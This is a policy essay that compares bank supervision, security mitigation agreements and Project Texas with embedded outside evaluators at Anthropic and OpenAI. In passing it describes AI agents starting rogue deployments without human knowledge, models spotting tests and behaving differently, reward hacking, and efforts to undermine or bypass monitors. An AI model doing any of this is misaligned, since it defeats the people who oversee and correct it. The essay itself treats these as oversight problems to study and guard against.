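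Distance was also a problem at JPMorgan, as it would be for a lab with scattered data centers. The examiners worked at the bank, but the traders were in London. The OCC had five examiners in London who did no continuous supervision of any bank, and it did not send them to examine the traders. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale E* (Zeissler and Metrick 2014) describes how several agencies supervised different parts of the company. At the end of each month, the bank moved the positions from its own books to a subsidiary that the Federal Reserve regulated. OCC examiners told the Treasury OIG that they did not know whether the Federal Reserve reviewed these transfers.

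An examiner sitting near the traders might have learned sooner that they were hiding losses by recording the portfolio at flattering prices, which they discussed openly by phone. One complained that the gap between the recorded prices and the market's was "getting idiotic". The calls were on tape because British rules required banks to record conversations about trades, and JPMorgan's own investigators listened to them in June. A regulator with access to those recordings could have learned the same thing from an office in Washington. It would first have needed a reason to listen, such as the more than 330 limit breaches.

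The OCC later added derivatives experts and told examiners at large trading operations that they should generally review profits, losses and limit breaches every day. Every finding about trading now needed a deadline, and examiners had to check progress quarterly. The agency also fined the bank $300 million.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank noticed and recorded many of its problems. The bank's deposits came mainly from technology start-ups and their investors, and most of the money was above the deposit insurance limit. The bank put much of it into bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw their deposits. On March 9, 2023, the withdrawals turned into a run, and California's bank regulator closed the bank the next day.

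The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision seven weeks later. Staff who had not supervised the bank wrote it, with access to internal messages and the full supervisory record. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) warned that the staff had worked quickly and with the benefit of hindsight. The Federal Reserve also released confidential documents that it normally keeps private, so outsiders can follow the supervision almost month by month.

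Supervisors rated the bank's management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021, while the bank grew very quickly. In February 2021, it passed $100 billion in assets, and a new team with experience of larger banks began to take over. That November, the team reported six weaknesses in the bank's preparations for a sudden loss of deposits. It considered lowering the bank's rating but waited, partly because the previous team had called the bank satisfactory only months before. In May 2022, it told the bank that its board, risk managers and internal auditors were falling short, and in August it lowered the rating.

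A downgrade like that normally leads to a written agreement that commits the bank to specific repairs. Supervisors were still passing a draft back and forth when the bank failed seven months later. By then it had 31 open findings, three times the average for similar banks, according to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). In announcing the review, the Federal Reserve (2023) conceded that when its supervisors found weaknesses, they "did not take sufficient steps" to get them fixed.

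The Federal Reserve review gives several reasons for the delay. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticizing one. In 2021, they dropped a planned agreement about the bank's technology because they expected policymakers to oppose it. Staffing also fell behind the industry's growth. Between 2016 and 2022, the banking industry's assets grew 37 percent while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank 3 percent. The hours spent on Silicon Valley Bank fell from 2017 to 2019, even though it was growing fast. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) likewise found that supervision had not kept up with the bank's size and complexity.

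Some critics think the supervisors were working on the wrong things. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) compared some examinations to management consulting and argued that examiners should concentrate on the core risks to a bank's finances. The 31 open findings partly support this. About a dozen dealt with technology and data security, and only one, from November 2022, dealt with interest rates. Supervisors had put off a full examination of that risk until the third quarter of 2023. But six findings concerned the danger of losing deposits, which is what destroyed the bank, and they had been open for 16 months.

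An AI lab can train and release several models in 16 months, so supervisors who took that long would often be asking the lab to fix a model it had already replaced.

### Checking a bank's own models

Both banks changed a model when they did not like its results. At Silicon Valley Bank, one measure of interest-rate risk had been over its limit for years. In April 2022, managers began to assume that customers would keep their deposits there longer, which lowered the measured risk without removing any actual risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the review. In October, the bank also changed the assumptions in its test of whether it could survive a wave of withdrawals. Two of these changes reduced the cash it appeared to need over 30 days by about $8 billion and $5 billion. Supervisors knew about these changes and planned to look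 into them in 2023.

From 2011, American regulators' guidance called for banks to test a model before relying on it, have people other than its developers examine its logic, and compare its forecasts with what happened. Examiners check whether a bank has done this work properly and do not usually build a model of their own. This fits the Federal Reserve's general approach, in which a bank is responsible for finding and managing its own risks and supervisors judge how well it does so. The Federal Reserve also makes its own assessment of a large bank's capital and of its liquidity, which is the cash it can raise quickly.

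An examiner reviewing a model of interest-rate risk, for example, might ask to see past forecasts alongside actual results, how far the answer moves when the bank changes an important assumption, and who outside the modeling team has challenged the bank's choices. Silicon Valley Bank did not compare its forecasts with results, and it rarely tested its assumptions. Supervisors had not looked closely enough to challenge this. While the bank was still classed as regional, one examiner had two or three weeks to cover its interest-rate risk and investments, and sometimes its liquidity and model controls as well. In November 2022, supervisors finally called the interest-rate model unreliable because it had predicted rising income while income was falling.

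On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk management, which examiners had used to check banks' models. Banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old version, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The new guidance keeps the main ideas, including testing, independent checks and clear responsibility for each model, and the agencies expect it to be most useful to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. But the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The guidance also currently excludes generative and agentic AI, the kinds of systems that frontier labs make, because both are new and changing quickly. The agencies said they would ask for public comment on how banks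 use these systems.

Other changes have weakened supervision too. In October 2025, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced plans to cut the staff of the Board's supervision division by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. The same month, the OCC and the FDIC proposed limiting formal findings mostly to practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. The proposal would address the complaint that examiners act as management consultants, but it could also make it harder to issue warnings like those about Silicon Valley Bank's board and auditors in May 2022, which described bad management before the losses were obvious.

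### Whether distance matters

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, tests whether closer supervision makes banks safer. The Federal Reserve divides the country into twelve districts, and its supervisors give more attention to the largest banks in each. A bank in the top five of one district may be the same size as a lower-ranked bank in another. The paper compares top-ranked banks with similar ones in other districts. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and steadier earnings, without growing more slowly or making less money. This is good evidence that supervisors' time matters, but the paper does not test whether it matters where they spend it.

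Kandrac and Schlusche studied what happened after the regulator of savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, moved a district office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas in 1983. Most of the supervisory staff did not move, and examinations became much less frequent until the office hired replacements. Lenders in the district took more risks than those elsewhere, and their failures cost more. The new office was closer to the many lenders in Texas, so the harm came from losing experienced staff rather than from distance. An AI supervisor that lost its few experts to the labs would face the same danger, wherever its offices were.

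A study by Gopalan, Kalda and Manela comes closest to testing the effect of distance. They compared banks whose nearest OCC field office had closed with similar nearby banks that answered to a different regulator. After the closures, the affected banks paid out more cash, relied more on borrowed money and became more likely to fail. They concluded that being near banks helps supervisors monitor them. However, a field office is a local base for examiners who travel to many banks, and closing one may disrupt relationships and staffing as well as increase travel distances.

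These results suggest that an AI regulator should worry about losing contact with the companies it oversees, but they provide much less evidence about whether it needs staff stationed inside each one. All three studies also depend on having many similar firms to compare, with years of accounts and many failures. There are only a few frontier labs, and none has had the kind of catastrophe the proposals are meant to prevent, so nobody could run the same tests on them.

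Closeness also raises the risk that supervisors will side with the firm, which economists call regulatory capture. GAO warned in 2019 that the OCC could do more to guard against it. For senior supervisors, the Federal Reserve already has the five-year limit that Wills proposes, though some can get extensions. At the New York Fed, their stints averaged about 2.3 years. Frequent moves protect supervisors' independence, but they also leave soon after learning how a firm works. At an AI lab, where the technical work changes constantly, that loss of knowledge might be greater.

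The JPMorgan case shows signs of regulatory capture but does not prove it. The bank's staff sometimes lectured examiners for being too intrusive, and the OCC tolerated delays in answering its requests. On May 11, 2012, the day after JPMorgan announced the $2 billion loss, the head of the OCC's large-bank division told the new Comptroller that the loss was mainly an embarrassment and that the bank was good at managing financial risk. He may have been captured, or he may have shared most of Wall Street's high opinion of the bank. Supervisors of a leading AI lab could likewise overrate its risk management.

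### Agreed measures of risk

Bank supervisors start from measures that the whole industry understands, which AI labs lack. Two of these measures estimate how much a one-percentage-point move in interest rates would change a bank's income over the next year and the value of its assets minus its liabilities. Large banks must also hold enough cash and easily sold assets to get through 30 days of stress. An examiner can compare each number with a limit and ask the bank to explain any breach.

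Banks can misjudge their risk by relying on the wrong measure. Silicon Valley Bank's managers focused on next year's income and paid little attention to the longer-term measure, which was the one that showed trouble. But events can prove a bank's forecast wrong within months, as they did there. Banks also fail often enough for regulators to learn from the pattern. In 2011, the Federal Reserve's inspector general reviewed 35 failures from the previous three years to find common causes, as the Federal Reserve noted in its own review.

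A frontier lab can report how often its model refuses a dangerous request or how many steps of a cyberattack it completes, but there is no agreed score at which the model becomes too dangerous to use. The lab may also have chosen the test. If it changed the test after a bad result, as both banks changed their models, a supervisor might spot the change in the records, but without a standard it would be hard to prove that the new test was worse. The supervisor would start without a limit like the one JPMorgan broke, and would have to argue with the lab about where to set one.

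## Security agreements that put monitors inside software and telecom firms

The law lets bank examiners demand information from every bank. Two American committees get comparable access to software and telecom companies through contracts called mitigation agreements. Each committee has a say over something a company wants, such as foreign investment or a license, and may let it go ahead if the company accepts security conditions and monitors to check them. These agreements cover code as well as data, and most of the monitors don't work for the government.

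### Approval in exchange for oversight

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American companies, and some smaller investments and real estate deals, for national security risks. The Treasury chairs it, and its other members include the Departments of Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. The review takes up to 45 days, and an investigation can add another 45. If the committee finds a risk it cannot resolve, it can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to stop it.

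Filing with CFIUS is voluntary for most deals, but the committee can review an unreported deal even after it has closed, and the president can order the buyer to sell. A buyer that files and wins approval gets a "safe harbor", meaning the government will not reopen the case unless, for example, the company gave it false information or seriously broke its agreement. Companies therefore have reason to sign security agreements and comply with them. In its annual report to Congress for 2025, CFIUS counted 25 filings in which it adopted security conditions, about 12 percent of the total. In seven cases, the parties gave up the deal because the committee could find no conditions that would work or because they would not accept the ones it proposed.

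Team Telecom does a similar job for communications licenses. The Attorney General chairs it, and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security are the other members. A company needs a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to carry calls or data between the United States and other countries, or to bring an undersea cable ashore. When an applicant has substantial foreign ownership, the FCC usually asks Team Telecom for advice. The team can recommend that the FCC grant the license, refuse it, or grant it only if the company follows a security agreement. A company that breaks the agreement can lose its license.

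### What a company signs

A typical agreement gives some people inside the company duties to the government. CFIUS may require a security officer and a board director or observer, each subject to its approval. The security officer works for the company, handles daily compliance and stays in touch with the agencies.

Directors normally owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. TikTok negotiated an agreement, which the US government never signed, under which the directors of its American data unit would have owed a duty to that government. Ama Adams, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray (2023), said of this duty that she had "never seen language, per se, to that extent". Christopher Simkins, a former CFIUS official who gave evidence for TikTok, thought it less unusual. He wrote in a declaration published by the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) that CFIUS had borrowed the idea from the Defense Department,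 which uses such directors at foreign-owned contractors that do classified work. He conceded that TikTok's version was stricter, because a foreign parent can normally appoint at least one of its own people to the board.

The agreement can also bring in outsiders. TikTok's draft of August 2022 is a detailed public example, printed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024), a collection of documents from the company's later lawsuit. TikTok's data unit would have hired and paid an independent monitor, but the agencies could have rejected its choice. The monitor would have owed its legal duty to the agencies and reported directly to them. It would have attended every meeting of the unit's board and security committee, inspected documents and access logs (records of who used which system and when), and told the agencies of any suspected violation within a day. The agencies could have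 ordered the monitor's dismissal at any time, but TikTok would have needed their consent to dismiss it and could not have withheld payment in retaliation.

Auditors would have worked on similar terms. TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, would have paid for an audit to confirm that they had destroyed their old copies of Americans' data, and the auditor would have sent the results to the agencies within three days.

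Other conditions deal with systems. In 2025, CFIUS required some companies to limit who could use particular technology, separate their computer networks, keep certain operations in the United States, or get the government's agreement before moving stored data. Some agreements also require outsiders to review source code. Simkins had set up such reviews for telecom equipment and biometric identity systems.

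Officials can demand reports, ask questions and inspect the company in person or remotely. TikTok's draft agreement let them inspect servers, records and premises in the United States on one day's notice, or with none in an emergency. That right extended to contractors. A company that breaks an agreement can be fined up to $5 million per violation or, in some cases, the full value of the deal. The old limit was $250,000, according to White & Case's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report key takeaways*.

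### How closely officials check

At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. Officials made 40 site visits that year, about one for every six agreements. A year earlier there had been 242 agreements and 79 visits, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The long government shutdown, which disrupted the committee for about a month and a half, may explain some of the drop, according to Clifford Chance's *CFIUS Annual Report 2025* (2026). On a visit, officials interview executives and ordinary staff, inspect records and systems, and verify access controls. Between visits, they depend on the company, its security officer and any outside monitor to report problems.

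T-Mobile, whose largest shareholder is Germany's Deutsche Telekom, signed a security agreement in 2018 to get its merger with Sprint approved. In 2020 and 2021, it failed to prevent unauthorized access to some sensitive data and did not report some of the incidents promptly. The company blamed technical problems during the merger. CFIUS said the late reporting had delayed its efforts to investigate and limit the harm. In August 2024, the committee announced that T-Mobile had paid a $60 million penalty, which the National Law Review noted was the committee's largest up to then.

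Officials were much slower to act against China Telecom's American subsidiary. The subsidiary, which belongs to a Chinese state-owned company, promised in 2007 to protect its American customers' records so that it could keep its FCC authorizations. A Senate subcommittee found in 2020 that officials had visited it only twice since the 2007 promise. That April, the agencies on Team Telecom urged the FCC to revoke the authorizations, partly because the company had given the government inaccurate information about where it stored the records. The FCC revoked them in October 2021, after the government had relied on the company's word for most of the previous 14 years.

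The Trump administration wants fewer agreements that last indefinitely. The America First Investment Policy of February 2025, quoted by the law firm A&O Shearman, calls for specific steps that companies can finish by a deadline instead of "perpetual and expensive compliance obligations". The effect looks small so far, and the law firm Fenwick concludes that the policy has not yet meaningfully changed the committee's practice. CFIUS ended 23 agreements in 2025, compared with 25 in 2024, and adopted conditions in the same number of cases both years. The share of deals cleared with conditions had already fallen from about 15 percent in 2023 to 8 percent in 2024, according to Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026*.

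If officials do follow the policy closely, it will suit risks that a company can remove by a deadline, such as by deleting a database, better than risks in software that always needs more security work because engineers keep changing it.

### Project Texas

TikTok's agreement was an unusually ambitious attempt to monitor a large software company this way. ByteDance bought the app Musical.ly in November 2017 and moved most of its users to TikTok the following year. CFIUS sent its first questions almost two years after the purchase. In August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's American operations, but the government did not enforce the order while the two sides negotiated. TikTok submitted its final draft of the arrangement, which it called Project Texas, on August 23, 2022.

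The government worried mainly that Chinese authorities might get hold of data about TikTok's 170 million American users or secretly influence which videos those users saw. According to Lawfare, TikTok's answer was a new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, that would take over the most sensitive work, including access to American users' data and decisions about what content to allow. The government would approve the subsidiary's three directors and its senior managers. Oracle, an American cloud company, would store the data and host the software. ByteDance's engineers, including some in China, would keep writing the code, including the algorithm that recommends videos.

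ByteDance would send each update to a "transparency center", where Oracle would inspect the code. Once Oracle had approved the update, Oracle and the new subsidiary would deploy it from Oracle's cloud without ByteDance's involvement. Another firm, the source code inspector, would check that they had reviewed the code properly. If TikTok used unreviewed code or broke the rules on protected data, the government could order the service suspended, a power TikTok called a "kill switch".

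Oracle would have had more control over TikTok's software than a resident inspector has over a reactor, because it could have blocked updates from reaching users. This would not have required stationing an official permanently at TikTok.

### Why officials turned it down

David Newman, a senior Justice Department official, explained the decision in a declaration in the U.S. Supreme Court record. His most basic objection was that some American data would still go to China and that ByteDance's executives would still have influence over the American business. He also doubted that either the government or Oracle had the resources to verify that TikTok was complying.

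ByteDance told the government that TikTok's software contained 2 billion lines of code. For comparison, Newman put Windows at about 50 million. Oracle estimated that it would need three years to review TikTok's code even if the code didn't change, and ByteDance changed it regularly.

Simkins thought this comparison was misleading. The 2 billion lines included server software as well as the app on users' phones, and the iPhone app had only 18.6 million. Reviewers also read only selected parts by hand, while using automated scans and comparing borrowed open-source code with the public originals. Under the draft, Oracle would have to finish its initial review in 180 days and could then concentrate on changes to the code. It would also run the finished software in a secure environment to see how it behaved.

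Simkins makes a good case that the number of lines of code was not the main difficulty. But Newman raised another objection, which more reviewers would not have solved. TikTok employees could promote a video by hand, a practice called "heating", and the same code could serve ordinary commercial purposes or spread propaganda. The results might not reveal the difference either, because a video that suits the Chinese government may also be popular with Americans.

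Simkins replied that each promotion campaign would have an identification number and need the new subsidiary's approval, and that Oracle and the monitor could compare the records with TikTok's written policies. These checks would probably catch someone who promoted a video without permission, but they would be less useful if an employee gave a plausible commercial reason for a campaign with a political purpose.

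Newman saw the same problem with data. Monitors could see that information had gone to ByteDance, but they would not know what ByteDance did with it or what its staff discussed with Chinese officials. He therefore thought that any such agreement needed a basic level of trust, and that ByteDance did not have it. One of his reasons was a Forbes report that ByteDance had fired four internal auditors for improperly tracking journalists through their internet addresses.

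In April 2024, Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. A federal appeals court upheld the law that December, and the Supreme Court did the same in January 2025. The appeals judges said that the adequacy of Oracle's review was a matter of judgment, and they deferred to the government's judgment. They did not decide whether Oracle could have done the work well enough.

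### The 2026 joint venture

The eventual deal kept much of the technical plan but changed the owners. In January 2026, a joint venture took over responsibility for data protection, algorithm security and content moderation at TikTok in the United States. ByteDance kept just under 20 percent, and Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15 percent, according to Fortune (2026). ByteDance can choose one of the seven directors but has no place on the security committee, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

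*TikTok divestiture deal closes* (Axios, 2026) reported that the TikTok venture licenses the recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American users' data. Oracle keeps the algorithm in its American cloud and audits compliance with the security terms. It also helps the venture review source code continuously, according to the announcement on Silver Lake's website.

Oracle's code review therefore became acceptable once ByteDance no longer controlled the American business, which fits Newman's view that trust in the owner was a central problem. But Oracle now audits a business it partly owns, whereas under Project Texas it would have been a contractor checking another company. CFIUS has required other companies to ensure that their monitors and auditors avoid or disclose conflicts of interest. The White House described Oracle's monitoring as independent, but a 15 percent owner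 has an obvious reason to want the business to look secure.

### Applying the model to an AI lab

An AI lab could accept many of the same terms without having government officials in the building. A monitor could get access to the lab's code, job records and access logs wherever the lab stores them. Inspection rights could extend to contractors, as in TikTok's draft agreement, and so cover the companies whose data centers the lab rents. The lab could also need the monitor's approval before staff started using a new checkpoint, much as ByteDance would have needed Oracle's approval for an update. The monitor could then examine models used only inside the lab.

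Source-code review would be less informative at a lab than at TikTok. A monitor could read the training code and compare each version with the last. But nobody can read a model's weights in the same way, and a short edit to the program that grades a model's attempts can greatly change how the model behaves. The monitor would also have to test the model and study its transcripts.

Newman's point about heating applies here too. A lab might say it is training a model to write better software for customers, but the same training could make the model better at building its successor, and the job records might not show which purpose the lab cared about more. A monitor who could interview the researchers and read their messages might find out, but would need to know the work well enough to recognize a misleading answer.

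Few officials know AI training well. In 2025, the Treasury set up an in-house technical office for CFIUS with scientists, engineers and data specialists, but they have to examine foreign investments in many industries. A government that wanted monitors for AI labs would probably recruit from the same small group as the evaluators who already work inside labs under private contracts. Newman wrote that risks were especially hard to control by agreement when the industry changed fast, the risks came from several directions and the conditions had to last forever. He considered it simpler to control physical access to an object or a building, but frontier AI labs are close to his harder case.

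Unlike with ByteDance, the government does not generally suspect American labs of taking orders from a hostile state, so it could probably trust them to keep some promises without constant checks. But T-Mobile was not working for a foreign power either, and it still reported some incidents late.

The monitor's contract may be the most useful part of these agreements to copy. Like a lab hiring a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, TikTok would have chosen and paid its monitor, but the agencies could have blocked the appointment or a dismissal. Similar terms would make it much harder for a lab to punish an honest monitor. A monitoring firm might still want consulting work from the same lab later, so a ban on such work for a few years would help. The government would also need staff to act on what the monitor reported. The OCC failed to act when JPMorgan reported its limit breaches.

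The government could not impose such a contract on a lab at will, because CFIUS needs a transaction to review. Its authority covers only the national security risks that arise from a foreign investment. It might require a lab to keep a foreign shareholder away from its weights, but it could not use that investment to regulate everything the lab's models do. If the lab raised its money from Americans, CFIUS might have nothing to review. Team Telecom has a similar limitation, since a lab does not need a telecom license to train a model.

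Government contracts could give officials another way to place monitors in AI labs. Newman explained that foreign-owned defense contractors comply with their security agreements because they would otherwise lose profitable classified work. An AI lab that wanted such work might accept monitoring for a similar reason. But it could give up the contract if the conditions became too burdensome, and a government that depended on the lab's models might be reluctant to let the lab leave.

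Congress could require monitoring without waiting for a deal by making it a condition of training models above a certain size, as in the system Wills proposes. Officials could then use an agreement with each lab to settle details such as which logs the monitor receives, how quickly the lab must report an incident, and which checkpoints need approval before use.

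## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Congress has not required any frontier lab to admit monitors, but in the autumn of 2026 two labs agreed to do so by contract. Anthropic gave a team from METR workspace in its offices and access to its internal tools. OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organizations. These embedded evaluators have no legal powers, but the arrangements are the closest any AI company has come to having a resident inspector.

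### Testing from outside

In late 2025, OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of its models and sometimes let them read the models' written reasoning, but the testers needed its written approval before publishing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of their contracts, which made the output of unreleased models and the contract terms confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its testers, though some declined, and no payment depended on what they found.

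METR got better terms in early 2026 for a study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and told it how staff used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against security measures.

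The four companies had no right to approve the final report. But according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any of them could have withdrawn silently partway through. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not think central. It acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected such choices.

Testers often got a model only shortly before its public release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research shares Bennett's worry that testing at that stage comes too late to catch harm from internal use. It adds that the danger depends partly on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff run the model, and that a model may recognize a test and behave differently. Apollo, which studies whether models scheme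 against their developers, argued that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

### Two pledges and a list of conditions

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an alternative in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He called on every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei was responding to the summer's incidents and to AI's growing role in building new AI. Evaluators were the first step in his plan to slow AI progress, because other companies and governments would need some way to verify a promise to go slower. Anthropic committed to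 this step immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the other companies.

*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators would stay permanently and have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent, but a bank cannot send its supervisors away, and they can order it to fix problems. The New York Fed had also begun moving its teams out of the banks by 2014.

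Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching promise the same day. Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and the auditing institute that Miles Brundage founded, published an open letter setting out its conditions. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the conditions are that evaluators should have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as a company's internal assessors, and should be able to reach the board, publish their results and work without fear of retaliation. Each lab should also admit several evaluators with different specialties.

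OpenAI published its own principles on September 22. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted evaluators to examine its safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a company has the risks of an activity, such as a training run, under control. It includes the evidence, the assumptions and any remaining risk. Evaluators would check whether the evidence supported the argument, whether staff had met its conditions, and whether training rewarded deception. They would also try to bypass the safeguards on OpenAI's models. OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them, and the option to request redactions.

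*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a company's own claims are a flawed starting point for evaluators because they are too vague to verify and leave out important questions. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wanted evaluators to investigate more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Companies could then learn from one another's safety methods, and outside scientists could judge the evaluators' work. The argument is persuasive because there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so a checker could confirm every statement in a weak safety case and still miss the danger.

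### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made commitments. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers of protection: technical controls on frontier models, an internal team to monitor them, independent audits, and board oversight. The controls include protections against AI systems gaining access they should not have, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

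The Accord is voluntary, and the phrase "morally binding" in the Free Press Journal's headline suggests that a company would risk little legally by breaking it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as telling the companies to police themselves. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The Accord left room for later federal legislation.

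An independent audit can involve much less than Amodei had promised. An auditor might visit for a month, compare some records with a standard and leave without seeing a training run in progress. The Accord therefore gave companies that disliked embedded evaluators an easier commitment to cite.

### METR at Anthropic

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people and that Anthropic had given them equipment and workspace. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face.

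Anthropic wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as its own staff did. It said it could not publish all the relevant information, because some would help malicious users and some, such as details of its training and computing power, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and publish their conclusions, with their reasoning and whatever evidence they could share.

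Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasized that Anthropic could not veto what METR published. This was a real change from the terms of a review that METR had agreed to before the new arrangement and published on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only small changes in response to its comments. But the reviewers had relied on a single internal document.

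The first results under the new terms came on November 5 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed important items it could and could not discuss. Some were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

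The outcome is awkward for Anthropic's original pledge, because the company did not control the conclusions but did decide how much of the supporting evidence readers could see. Redaction also became more of a problem as access improved, since a team that sees more secrets will base more of its argument on them. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible in this case, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help a rival do the same. But outsiders cannot check whether every cut was necessary, and evidence that embarrassed the company might also be useful to a competitor.

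METR did use its freedom to disagree. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, drew on a private version of the August report and a lot of other internal data. METR agreed that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set for this risk. Testers who had seen only a released model could hardly have challenged the company on that point.

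### OpenAI's four pilots

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. The four organizations' staff could use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes common protocols for a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and time to deal with findings before publication. The protocols also provide for "cool off periods", which usually restrict people from moving too quickly between a company and its overseers.

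Apollo Research has the largest announced team. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will ask whether training rewarded this behavior, whether strong tests bring it out, whether it happened during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

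Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI, starting in early December. It will assess the tests that OpenAI uses after training to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models, so its report will cover only released ones. Internal use, however, is one of the main reasons for having evaluators inside a lab. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

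METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, looking for misbehavior that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can choose what to investigate within that run and adjust its searches as it learns more. It has also tested OpenAI's monitoring systems and has a preliminary agreement with the company to test them again.

Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. Its researchers will use Goodfire's software to study models' internal calculations during training and help OpenAI find and fix problems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the main audience for the work is its own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. The work could make the models safer without giving the public much independent assurance.

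In the table, "common protocol" refers to the rules OpenAI announced for all four pilots.

| Evaluator | Scope | What it can reach | Redaction and publication | Approval of people | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months; whether models undermine controls | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records, researchers | OpenAI can request cuts to confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI pre-approves employees for discussions | Common protocol; Apollo can explain limits publicly |
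| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, unpaid; quality of alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety-case documents | OpenAI can request cuts; no published results on internal-only models | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff | OpenAI contact, then executives and the board's safety committee |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in one large reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Common protocol | Common protocol on conflicts | Common protocol |
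| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals; monitoring and debugging training | Internal calculations, studied with Goodfire's software | Findings mainly for OpenAI; some publication | Common protocol on conflicts | Common protocol |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, permanent under the September pledge; risk assessment | Internal tools and extensive non-public data | Anthropic can redact non-public information but cannot veto conclusions | Anthropic selects evaluators for expertise and independence | METR can disclose redactions that affected its findings |

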